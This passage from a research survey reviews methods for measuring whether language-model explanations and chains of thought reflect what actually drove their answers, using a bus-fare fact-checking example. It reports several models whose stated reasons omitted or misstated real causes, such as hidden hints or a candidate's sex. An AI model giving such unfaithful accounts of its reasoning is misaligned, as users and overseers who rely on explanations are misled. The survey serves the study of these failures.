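The strength of the first link varies greatly between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests how often an answer depends on an individual step of the written reasoning. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, the rate was below 18% on tests of sentiment and mathematics. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, it was 74–88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, medical questions. When the rate is low, the written steps may still be true,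 but a summary may present them as reasons for an answer that didn't depend on them, as in the global-warming example.

For the second link, the closest numbers concern the visible answer, not a developer's summary. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, breaks down the gap between reasoning texts and answers reported in *Lie to Me*. A keyword search looked for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer:

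| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning text mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning text does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning text left out the hint in about 12% of cases. When the reasoning did mention the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time, so most of the omissions occurred between the reasoning and the answer. The rates varied widely, and none of the 819 answers from gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint. The keywords used to detect mentions include common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are likely to appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the true loss between reasoning and answer may be smaller. Some models might also have chosen the wrong answer without the hint. These figures don't show whether a separate summariser would do better or worse than these answers.

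### Changing one recorded decision

A decision record makes the second link easy to test, because anyone who holds the record can edit it. The check has four steps:

1. Generate the explanation several times from the original record, to see how much it varies by chance.
2. Change one intermediate decision, along with the passage it is based on, and apply the system's rule again.
3. Generate the explanation from the changed record.
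4. See whether the explanation gives the changed decision the role it has under the rule.

In the bus-fare case, the original answers are "yes", "yes" and "no", and a single "no" makes the claim false. The last row below takes the record in the second row and changes it further.

| Record | Verdict under the rule | Reason the explanation should give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | The rise was 12%, not 20% |
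| The rise becomes 20% | True | The city cut its fares and ridership rose 20% |
| The rise is 20%, and the city did not cut its fares | False | The city did not cut its fares |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because they have the same verdict for different reasons. A model that writes its explanation to fit the word "false" could give the new-routes rationale both times, whereas a model that summarises the record has to switch from the percentage to the fares.

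The passage should change along with the answer, because if someone changes the third answer to "yes" but leaves "12%" in the passage, the record contradicts itself. Such a contradiction can be a useful separate test. A model that writes "true, although the rise was only 12%" is following the passage and not the answer. The test can't work on Altoe and colleagues' article writer, which never receives the answers.

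An explanation that lists all three answers can also pass too easily, because it will change whenever the record does without telling the reader which answer was decisive. Under a fixed rule, a program can work out the decisive answers and compare them with the reason given, but not just by reversing one answer at a time. If the city had not cut its fares and the rise was 12%, each "no" would be a sufficient reason for the verdict "false", so reversing only one of them would leave the verdict unchanged. Deleting evidence has the same problem when the model could also settle the claim from memory.

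The check starts from the record, so it doesn't test how the model reached its answer. To test that too, one can change the 12% in the report to 20% and have the system answer the question again. If it still answers "no", the answer did not come from the cited passage, and an explanation that cites the passage is wrong about the decision even if it matches the record.

Outsiders can't run the equivalent check on the summaries that come with commercial models. They would have to edit a step in the reasoning text and run the summariser again, but Anthropic and OpenAI give developers the full text only in encrypted form.

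## How faithfulness to the decision is measured

Most rationales come without a decision record that researchers could edit, so researchers have to find out in some other way what influenced the model and compare that with the reasons the rationale gives. Many change the input, the written reasoning or the model's weights and observe how the answer changes. Others measure which words influence the answer, or search the model's internal states for the reasons it stated. The choice of method matters because a test that detects missing reasons may not detect invented ones.

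### Inserting a word

The hint test changes the input, but researchers have to think of the hint beforehand. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, instead had a program search for words that change the answer. (Atanasova had also led the 2020 study of PolitiFact rulings.) Their flip test has four steps:

1. A model labels an input and explains the label.
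2. A program inserts a word or short phrase, trying four candidates at each of four positions.
3. If the label changes, the program looks for the inserted words in the new explanation.
4. If it finds none of them, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In symbols, W is the set of inserted words and e′ is the explanation of the new label:

if the label changes and W ∩ e′ = ∅, then e′ is unfaithful

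In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit and had to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" followed. It answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the program changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". The colour would justify that answer, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

The researchers tested four kinds of explanation model on three datasets and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. The highest rates of unfaithfulness on the three datasets were 37%, 52% and 59%. Each rate is the share of inputs for which at least one insertion exposed an unfaithful explanation, so trying more insertions would raise it. The rates don't measure how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

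An inserted word can also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the input. An explanation that names this other part would be accurate but fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues assume that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the label. That seems reasonable for a reader, who would want to know if adding "reportedly" to the bus-fare claim changed the verdict from "false" to "true", even if the word acted indirectly.

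Their other test builds a new input from the explanation, since the stated reasons should be enough to produce the same answer. One explanation read, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program turned this into a premise, "People are talking", and a sentence to judge, "They are having a chat". The model had answered "neutral" to the original input but answered that the new sentence followed from the new premise. The test works only when explanations have a predictable form, and on this dataset the program could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs.

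### Measuring how far the answer moves

*The Probabilities Also Matter* identifies two faults in the flip test. A model can pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation, because the copy always contains the inserted word. The test also counts only changes in the top answer, so an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a flip, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

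The remedy is to measure the whole shift in the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × sum over answers of |probability before − probability after|

The *correlational counterfactual test* then calculates the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means the explanations tend to mention insertions that matter and leave out those that don't.

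Suppose that a program makes four separate insertions into the bus-fare claim, with these invented results:

| Inserted word | Shift in probabilities | Does the rationale mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| "reportedly" | 0.6 | Yes |
| "popular" | 0.4 | No |
| "big" | 0.1 | Yes |
| "recently" | 0.0 | No |

The average shift is 0.275. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the correlation is 0.15 / √(0.2275 × 1), or about 0.31. If only "reportedly" changes the verdict, the flip test covers only the rationale for that change and records no fault. It doesn't count the omission of a word with a shift of 0.4 or the mention of one with a shift of 0.1.

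If the rationales had mentioned just the two most influential words, the correlation would have been 0.94. Even this ideal pattern doesn't reach 1, because each word is either mentioned or not, while the shifts vary in size. If the rationales had repeated the whole claim every time, all four insertions would count as mentioned. The rationales would again pass the flip test, but the correlation would be undefined because the mentions would not vary.

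The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite ways. These results are for Llama 2 70B, explaining its answers after giving them:

| Task | Flips the explanation failed to mention | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.17 |

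Explanations for common-sense questions score as the most faithful on the flip test but the least faithful on the correlation. These explanations tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

The correlation can still be misleading. A program only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so an explanation that uses the word in an illogical argument gets full credit, and one that uses a synonym gets none. The insertions were also all single adjectives or adverbs, so a model's explanations could reflect the influence of such words well and still omit the influence of a number or a source.

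### Changing a fact

The decisive difference between two inputs is often a fact that takes several words to express. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore edit "concepts", such as a person's age or income. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The researchers then calculate three quantities:

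- Causal effect of a concept = average of D(answers after the edit, answers before)
- Stated effect of a concept = share of explanations that present it as an influence
- Faithfulness = correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

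Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, and can also answer "Undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: stated effect | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
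| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| **Faithfulness** | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. The mention of rich and poor had evidently made it decline to choose, so its explanation misstated the reason. Matton and colleagues suspect that this results from safety training, which discourages models from answering questions that invite a stereotype.

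A correlation based on three concepts is unreliable, so the researchers fit a statistical model that also uses data from the other questions. For GPT-4o in the table, the plain correlation is −0.50, while the fitted score is −0.34. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts had a causal effect of 0.03, so there was almost no variation from which to calculate a correlation. It still received a score of 0.45, with a 90% interval from −0.18 to 1.00. Scores for single questions are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

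On 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o, again with wide and overlapping intervals. GPT-3.5 scored highest even though its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of safety measures, which most people would consider less harmful.

The method can also give the wrong result when facts imply one another. If the transport authority's report gives both the 12% rise and the passenger numbers for each year, removing the percentage may leave the verdict unchanged, even if the model had relied on it. The percentage would then appear to have no effect, and a truthful rationale that cited it would get a lower score.

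### Comparing what drives the answer and what drives the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, by Parcalabescu and Frank, proposes a measure that needs no specially written edits. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A program hides different selections of the input words and records how the probability of an output changes. A word's Shapley value is the average change that it makes when it joins the words already visible. The measure, CC-SHAP, has four steps:

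1. Calculate every input word's Shapley value, φ, for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values, so that the sizes add up to 1: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input word.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions.

The score is 1 if the input words contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. It is 0 if the two sets of contributions are unrelated, and it can be negative because a word can lower an output's probability.

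Suppose we consider only the words "fares", "12%" and "routes" from the material on the bus-fare claim, and their Shapley values for the verdict "false" are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| | "fares" | "12%" | "routes" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| The 12% rationale | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| The new-routes rationale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

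For the new-routes rationale, the products of the paired contributions add up to 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.17. Dividing this sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, √0.66 × √0.66, gives 0.26.

Real scores are much lower than 0.99, with averages from −0.21 to 0.35 across 11 open models and three tasks. Some mismatch is natural, because a model writing an explanation several sentences long has to draw on words that it does not need for a one-word answer. GPT-2 had the highest average, 0.35, on a task where it answered 49% of questions correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A high score therefore does not indicate a competent explanation.

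A more serious weakness is that CC-SHAP measures what influenced the explanation, not what the explanation means. In the temple-mound example, the professor's opinion probably influenced both the answer and the argument for it. The contributions may therefore match closely and the score may be high, even though the hint test rightly counts the explanation as unfaithful.

### The self-consistency objection

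Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but say the tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, or compare the inputs that influenced them, without examining the process that produced them. A model could use one set of parameters for its answers and another for its explanations, and they could still agree.

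On this view, the tests measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Looking inside the model wouldn't settle the matter immediately either, because nobody has established how much the two processes may differ before an explanation stops being faithful. To show how little the existing tests have in common, the researchers ran them on the same models and data. On one dataset, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ran from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. (Some tests examined explanations written after the answer and others examined chains of thought, so the results should differ somewhat.)

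The objection weakens the evidence from passing a test much more than the evidence from failing one. In the nursing example, swapping the candidates' sexes reversed the choice, but no explanation mentioned sex. The explanations therefore left out a cause of the decision, whatever happened inside the model. But mentioning sex would not have shown that they described the rest of the process correctly.

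### Damaging the written reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, researchers can edit the text and have the model answer again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes four such tests, each aimed at a different way for the reasoning to be unfaithful:

- *Truncation* cuts the text off after each sentence, to see whether the model had already settled on its answer.
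- *Corruption* puts a mistake into one sentence and lets the model continue from there, for the same purpose.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning, in case the model has hidden information in its choice of words.
- *Filler* replaces the text with dots, in case the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters. They found no sign that it did useful computation without writing it out, since dots did not improve its accuracy. They also found no sign of information hidden in the wording of its reasoning, since paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original.

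In one problem from the corruption test, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model continued from the mistake, calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

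For a score, they plot how often the answer matches the original against how much of the reasoning precedes the cut or the mistake, and measure the area above the curve. Roughly,

score = average over cutting points of (1 − share of matching answers)

A score of 0 means that the edits never changed an answer. These are three of the eight tasks:

| Task | Truncation score | Corruption score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
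|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The low scores for school science may mean only that the questions were easy. A model that can answer 96% of them directly has little need for written reasoning, but the reasoning it writes may still be faithful. Answers can also depend on the reasoning when it barely improves accuracy, as they fairly often did on the logic questions.

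A high score can also mislead. The model may follow a planted mistake because it is in the text it reads, even if it would otherwise have decided on other grounds. Conversely, the model may restore a deleted step from memory.

The same researchers used a cheaper measure to compare models of different sizes, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They took a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that a preference for certain letters can produce a high share. A model that always chooses option A never changes its answer, so it appears completely unfaithful whatever its reasoning contains. They corrected for this preference by dividing:

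normalised score = share of same answers with and without reasoning / share of same letters after shuffling the options

The correction creates another problem, because it can make a model look far less faithful simply for knowing the answers. In an invented example, a capable model gives the same, correct answer with and without reasoning on 90% of four-option questions. Shuffling moves the correct option, so this model chooses the same letter only about 25% of the time, and its score is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. The model that always chooses A scores 1 / 1 = 1, and a higher score means less faithful.

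Consistent with this, a linear fit on accuracy explains 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is too simple for something as complicated as faithfulness.

### Making the model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model itself:

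1. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, further training makes the model less likely to produce the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in it. The training adjusts only the layers that researchers believe store facts.
3. The altered model answers the original question directly, without any written reasoning.

The method gives two scores:

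- Hard score = 1 if unlearning any single step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise
- Soft score for a step = probability of the original answer before unlearning − probability after

Further tests check that the training has not simply damaged the model. The model should become less likely to write the target sentence, give the same answers as before to 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset, and do as well as before on a general knowledge test. Llama 3 8B's score on that test fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

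For the same model, unlearning a step changed the answers to 39.6% of one set of science questions, while planting a mistake in the text changed 16.2%. Unlearning also changed more answers in most other combinations of model and dataset. Exceptions include Phi-3 on questions that require several inferences, where unlearning changed 22.2% of answers and planted mistakes changed 49.7%.

Tutek and colleagues treat the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness. The model may give the same answer after unlearning because the explanation was unfaithful, but also because the unlearning was incomplete or the model had another valid way to reach the answer.

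Some of the changed answers could be accidents, though, which would make the score too high. For Llama 3.2 3B on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, unlearning a step left 96.1% of unrelated answers unchanged. The chains of thought had about five steps each. If unlearning each step had a 3.9% chance of changing the answer by accident, independently of the others, at least one of the five would change it about 18% of the time (1 − 0.961⁵). The reported rate was 68.6%, so accidents can't account for most of it, but a comparison with randomly chosen sentences would be more convincing.

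Another problem is that a step may just state the conclusion. In one example, the last step gives the model's answer, and unlearning it made that answer less likely. This would probably happen even if the rest of the reasoning had been an afterthought. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the soft scores (0.15). The researchers present this as further evidence that plausible steps need not be influential.

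The method also has to exclude any question that the model answers differently with and without written reasoning, because the researchers can't assume that both answers rest on the same reasons. But these are the questions where the written reasoning most clearly affected the decision.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, object that researchers using tests of this kind still infer what happened inside a model from whether its answer changed. The tests don't show which internal computations produced the answer.

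### Looking for the stated reason inside the model

A model that gives a reason for its answer may have some trace of that reason in its internal states. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, look for such traces in three steps. A helper model extracts the concepts that an explanation presents as reasons. An interpretation method then examines the states of the original model as it produced the answer and gives each concept a score, I(c). Finally, the researchers calculate the share of concepts that had a positive score:

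F = (number of stated concepts with I(c) > 0) / (number of stated concepts)

One way to measure faithfulness uses questions that require two steps, such as the home country of the person who directed the film *Persona*. The model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. A tool called Patchscopes then translates the model's internal states into words. If Bergman's name appears in at least one of the translations, the explanation counts as faithful.

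On a set of such questions, 68.8% of Gemma 2 27B's explanations passed when its answer was correct, and 60.2% passed when its answer was wrong. Across four models, the correct intermediate fact was detectable in only 48% to 65% of cases where the final answer was right. The models may have learned some direct associations, such as one between *Persona* and Sweden, and added Bergman only when asked to explain. Or the tool may have failed to detect intermediate facts that the models did use.

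Detecting a concept doesn't show that the model used it. The film's title could activate the concept of Bergman even if the answer came from a direct association. Bhan and colleagues therefore use a stronger method when the task is to classify news articles or legal documents. They find the direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a concept, subtract it to varying degrees, and measure how the probability of the answer changes. (As printed, the formula gives a positive score to concepts whose removal makes the answer more likely, which is presumably a sign error.) This method needs a list of concepts and labelled examples of each, which would be hard to prepare for claims that could be about any subject.

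The formula also doesn't penalise omissions, since it counts only the concepts that the explanation mentions. An explanation that gives one real reason and leaves out the professor's opinion scores a perfect 1. The flip test catches an explanation that leaves out the inserted word, but one that mentions it passes no matter how many invented reasons it adds, so the two tests would complement each other.

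### Removing what two runs have in common

Wang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, compare the model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after a chain of thought. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state down into a small number of active "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something that people can describe, such as a topic or a style of text. The procedure is:

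1. Record the internal state at the point where the model gives its answer directly.
2. Record it at the same point after the model has written its reasoning.
3. Use one autoencoder on both states and find the features that are active in both.
4. Subtract these shared features from the state in the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

Δp = P(answer | original state) − P(answer | state without the shared features)

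A large Δp means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the model has reasoned in writing. Removing an equal number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. The result was similar when the other features were chosen so that removing them altered the state by a similar amount.

In experiments on five open models and four datasets, cases with above-median feature overlap between two runs also had an above-median Δp only 54% of the time, when 50% would be chance. Finding that two runs share features is therefore not enough. Δp also varies by layer, by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recommend reporting either the highest Δp from any layer or the average across layers, but a model whose effect is concentrated in a few layers will score much higher on the first measure than on the second.

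Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most strongly active features, whether shared or not. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that features the model reuses matter almost as much as the strongest ones. But the shared features may largely be the strongest ones, in which case Δp would partly measure the effect of removing whatever was most active in the state. The researchers did check that the shared features were not merely representations of the answer itself.

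Δp also does not account for the content of the chain of thought. When a model answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, for example, the shared features included one for exam-style text and Chinese-to-English translation, but the written reasoning mentioned neither. More generally, the researchers found that influential shared features did not always appear in the text. A high Δp therefore shows that a model's direct and reasoned answers have a common basis, but the written reasoning may not reveal what it is.

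Most fact-checking organisations couldn't run these internal tests on the models they use. Unlearning requires access to a model's weights, and the other two methods require its internal states. Companies that sell access to closed models normally provide neither. They often withhold the probabilities of possible answers too, which CC-SHAP and the correlational counterfactual test need. With only the answers and explanations, an organisation can still change a fact in the input, ask the question many times, and compare how the answers and the stated reasons change, as Matton and colleagues did.

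## Do the measures detect unfaithful rationales?

A score calculated by changing a fact and comparing the answers with the stated reasons is useful only if unfaithful rationales tend to score worse than faithful ones. The measures hardly agree with one another, which is a reason to doubt that they do. Wang and colleagues compared their measure, Δp, with others on one model and one set of logic questions. Its rank correlation was about 0.10 with measures that edit the reasoning text and 0.25 with the unlearning score. Wang and colleagues regard these low correlations as natural, since each measure examines something different.

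To test a measure, researchers need rationales whose faithfulness they already know. They have obtained these by changing which statements a model treats as true, asking experts to label rationales, and designing tasks where the answer shows which steps produced it.

### One answer, two reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make two versions of a model that should give the same answer for different reasons. They edit one version to represent Rihanna as a researcher and the other to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first version but not to the second.

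*Diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs that a measure puts in the right order:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random scores would give 0.5. The four tasks are fact-checking with simple claims like the one about Rihanna, analogies between cities, counting objects, and questions that require several inferences. In the counting task, one version of the model might take a countertop to be a fruit and a grape to be furniture. Given "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit", it should still count two fruits, but they would be the countertop and the kiwifruit.

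The table ranks the measures by their average over the four tasks and two models, calculated from the published scores.

| Measure | Fact-checking, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fact-checking, Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP on a chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP on a rationale written afterwards | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.55 |
| Planting a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.51 |
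| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.49 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.02 |
| Inserting a word | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

No measure beat chance reliably on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five of eight cases, but on average it still put almost half the pairs in the wrong order.

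The zeros at the bottom make the results look worse than they are. The word-insertion test gives each explanation a pass or fail, and two explanations of the same answer will nearly always get the same result. The formula counts a tie as a failure, although a tie only means that the measure doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Zaman and Srivastava also found that graded versions of the other tests did far better than pass-or-fail versions, and they recommend graded scores. Much of that improvement may come from breaking ties. On the questions that require several inferences, grading raised the score for cutting the reasoning short from 0.06 to 0.49, which is what random tie-breaking would achieve.

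The high scores in the table also depend on how the model is edited. In the main experiments, the researchers "edited" the model by adding a new fact to the prompt. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the fact-checking score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for cutting the reasoning short fell from 0.752 to 0.484. They report that the two editing methods agree closely on fact-checking, with a correlation of 0.91 across the eight measures, but that figure depends on the two measures with scores near zero. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.37.

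Most of the explanations were also written to fit the edits rather than produced by the models. The six measures in the upper part of the table scored between 0.475 and 0.565 on fact-checking when Qwen wrote its own explanations.

We also can't be sure that every edit worked. The researchers checked whether each edited model scored its own explanation as less surprising than the other version's. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capitals. CC-SHAP's most extreme scores, 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, come from the analogy task. Without that task, paraphrasing has the highest average (0.56) and CC-SHAP on a chain of thought drops to 0.54.

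Faithfulness might be easier to measure in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. Between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the paraphrasing measure improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on fact-checking but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

The test covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, where the explanation states a fact that the model doesn't hold. The new-routes rationale for the bus-fare verdict is unfaithful in a different way, because the system had the fact about the routes but didn't use it. A measure could fail the Rihanna test and still detect this second kind. Inserting a word, for example, is meant to catch omissions, and it would probably fail the Rihanna test because neither explanation is likely to contain the inserted word.

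### Labels from experts

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 unedited chains of thought from four models answering questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. They labelled more than 300 chains unfaithful.

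The experts couldn't observe the models' computation, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common signs were skipped steps and explanations that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others. The experts' final agreement was high, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 to 0.97, but this was after they had discussed their disagreements.

The researchers ran eleven detectors on these chains, including two baselines (random guessing and a measure of how predictable the text is). They report F1 scores for identifying the unfaithful chains. The averages below are calculated from the published scores and are out of 100. The open models are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the closed ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

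| Detector | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging the whole chain | 72 | 52 |
| Model judging each step | 64 | 45 |
| Planting a mistake | 52 | 38 |
| Tracking the answer's probability through the steps | 47 | – |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 45 | 37 |
| Random guessing | 40 | 25 |
| Paraphrasing | 39 | 40 |
| Shuffling the options | 38 | 30 |
| Information gain | 38 | – |
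| Removing steps | 37 | 35 |
| Predictability of the text | 37 | – |

The judge that read the whole chain had the best score in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. A judging prompt that Shen and colleagues print describes unfaithful reasoning in nearly the same terms as the experts' instructions, so the judge and the experts were doing the same thing. The result shows that a language model can imitate these experts fairly well, but not whether the experts were right.

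One question in the collection asks for an ethnic group whose people love dancing. The model chose "The Irish are an ethnic group where people love dancing" instead of the correct option, that there is no group in which everyone loves dancing. The experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful and noted, "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". But a model that did reach this answer by reasoning from a stereotype might have written the same text.

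Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) object to expert labels because experts judge what they can read, so they may label a plausible reasoning chain faithful and a clumsy one unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against human ratings of faithfulness on similar grounds.

### Wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the experts' labels are closely tied to whether the answer was correct. In the released data, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. (The counts in Shen and colleagues' paper imply 52%.)

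They score detectors by *AUROC*, another name for the AUC that Li and colleagues used for medical predictions. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful rationale gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Suppose two unfaithful rationales score 0.7 and 0.3, and three faithful ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The unfaithful rationale scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that faithful rationales tend to get the higher suspicion scores. AUROC compares rationales for different questions, which diagnosticity doesn't do, and unlike F1 it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a rationale.

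| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 0.782 |
| Knowing only that the answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| Number of steps the earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 |
| Removing steps | 0.349 |

Only the judge beat the second row, which isn't a usable detector because it requires knowing the correct answers. Among wrong answers, where a fact-checker would most want help, Angdembay and colleagues couldn't show that any measure except the judge did better than chance. The judge's AUROC was 0.679 among wrong answers, down from 0.830 among correct ones.

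The step-removal measure did worse than chance because it gave faithful reasoning low scores. It counts reasoning as faithful if deleting a step lowers the probability of the answer. But a model that has really solved a problem can often work out the missing step, so the probability hardly changes. The average score was 0.23 for correct answers with faithful reasoning and 0.41 for correct answers that the experts thought the model had justified afterwards.

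Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts probably knew which answers were right, which may have influenced their labels. The same measure also did worse than chance on chains selected with hints instead of expert labels, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, that test isn't fully independent, because its "genuine" chains all came from problems the model could solve unaided, where removing a step would probably matter little.

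### Tasks whose answers reveal the steps

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva instead build tasks whose outputs reveal the intermediate steps. The bus-fare system could be tested similarly by asking it how many percentage points the claimed rise exceeded the real one by. An answer of 8 would indicate that it had read 12%, and an answer of 18 that it had misread the figure as 2%. An answer of "false" reveals much less, because both readings lead to it. If the system answered 18 but its rationale gave the figure as 12%, the rationale would very probably be unfaithful, and nobody would have to judge how the rationale read.

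Angdembay and colleagues tested measures on 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models and 13 tasks. Most measures performed close to chance. The best AUROC was 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps. At 0.70, if one faithful and one unfaithful rationale were paired at random, the faithful one would be rated more suspicious in about three of every ten pairs. Some of the measures that disturb the reasoning text scored below chance in this test too.

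These labels are better grounded than an expert's impression, but the tasks differ from ordinary verdicts. A model can often reach "false" by several routes, including the tone of the claim or something it remembers from training, and the verdict doesn't show which one it took. A task whose output reveals the steps leaves less room for such shortcuts. Such a task also can't easily represent a model that read the figures correctly and then deferred to an economist's opinion. The exact scores may therefore not carry over to fact-checking, but I see little reason to expect better ones, since a one-word verdict gives a measure less information.

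Angdembay and colleagues tested whether constructed cases resemble the ones that experts label. They made some unfaithful chains by giving a model the correct answer and telling it to justify that answer. They made others with hints, keeping chains in which the model had switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise each kind from the model's internal states, and applied them to the chains the experts had labelled.

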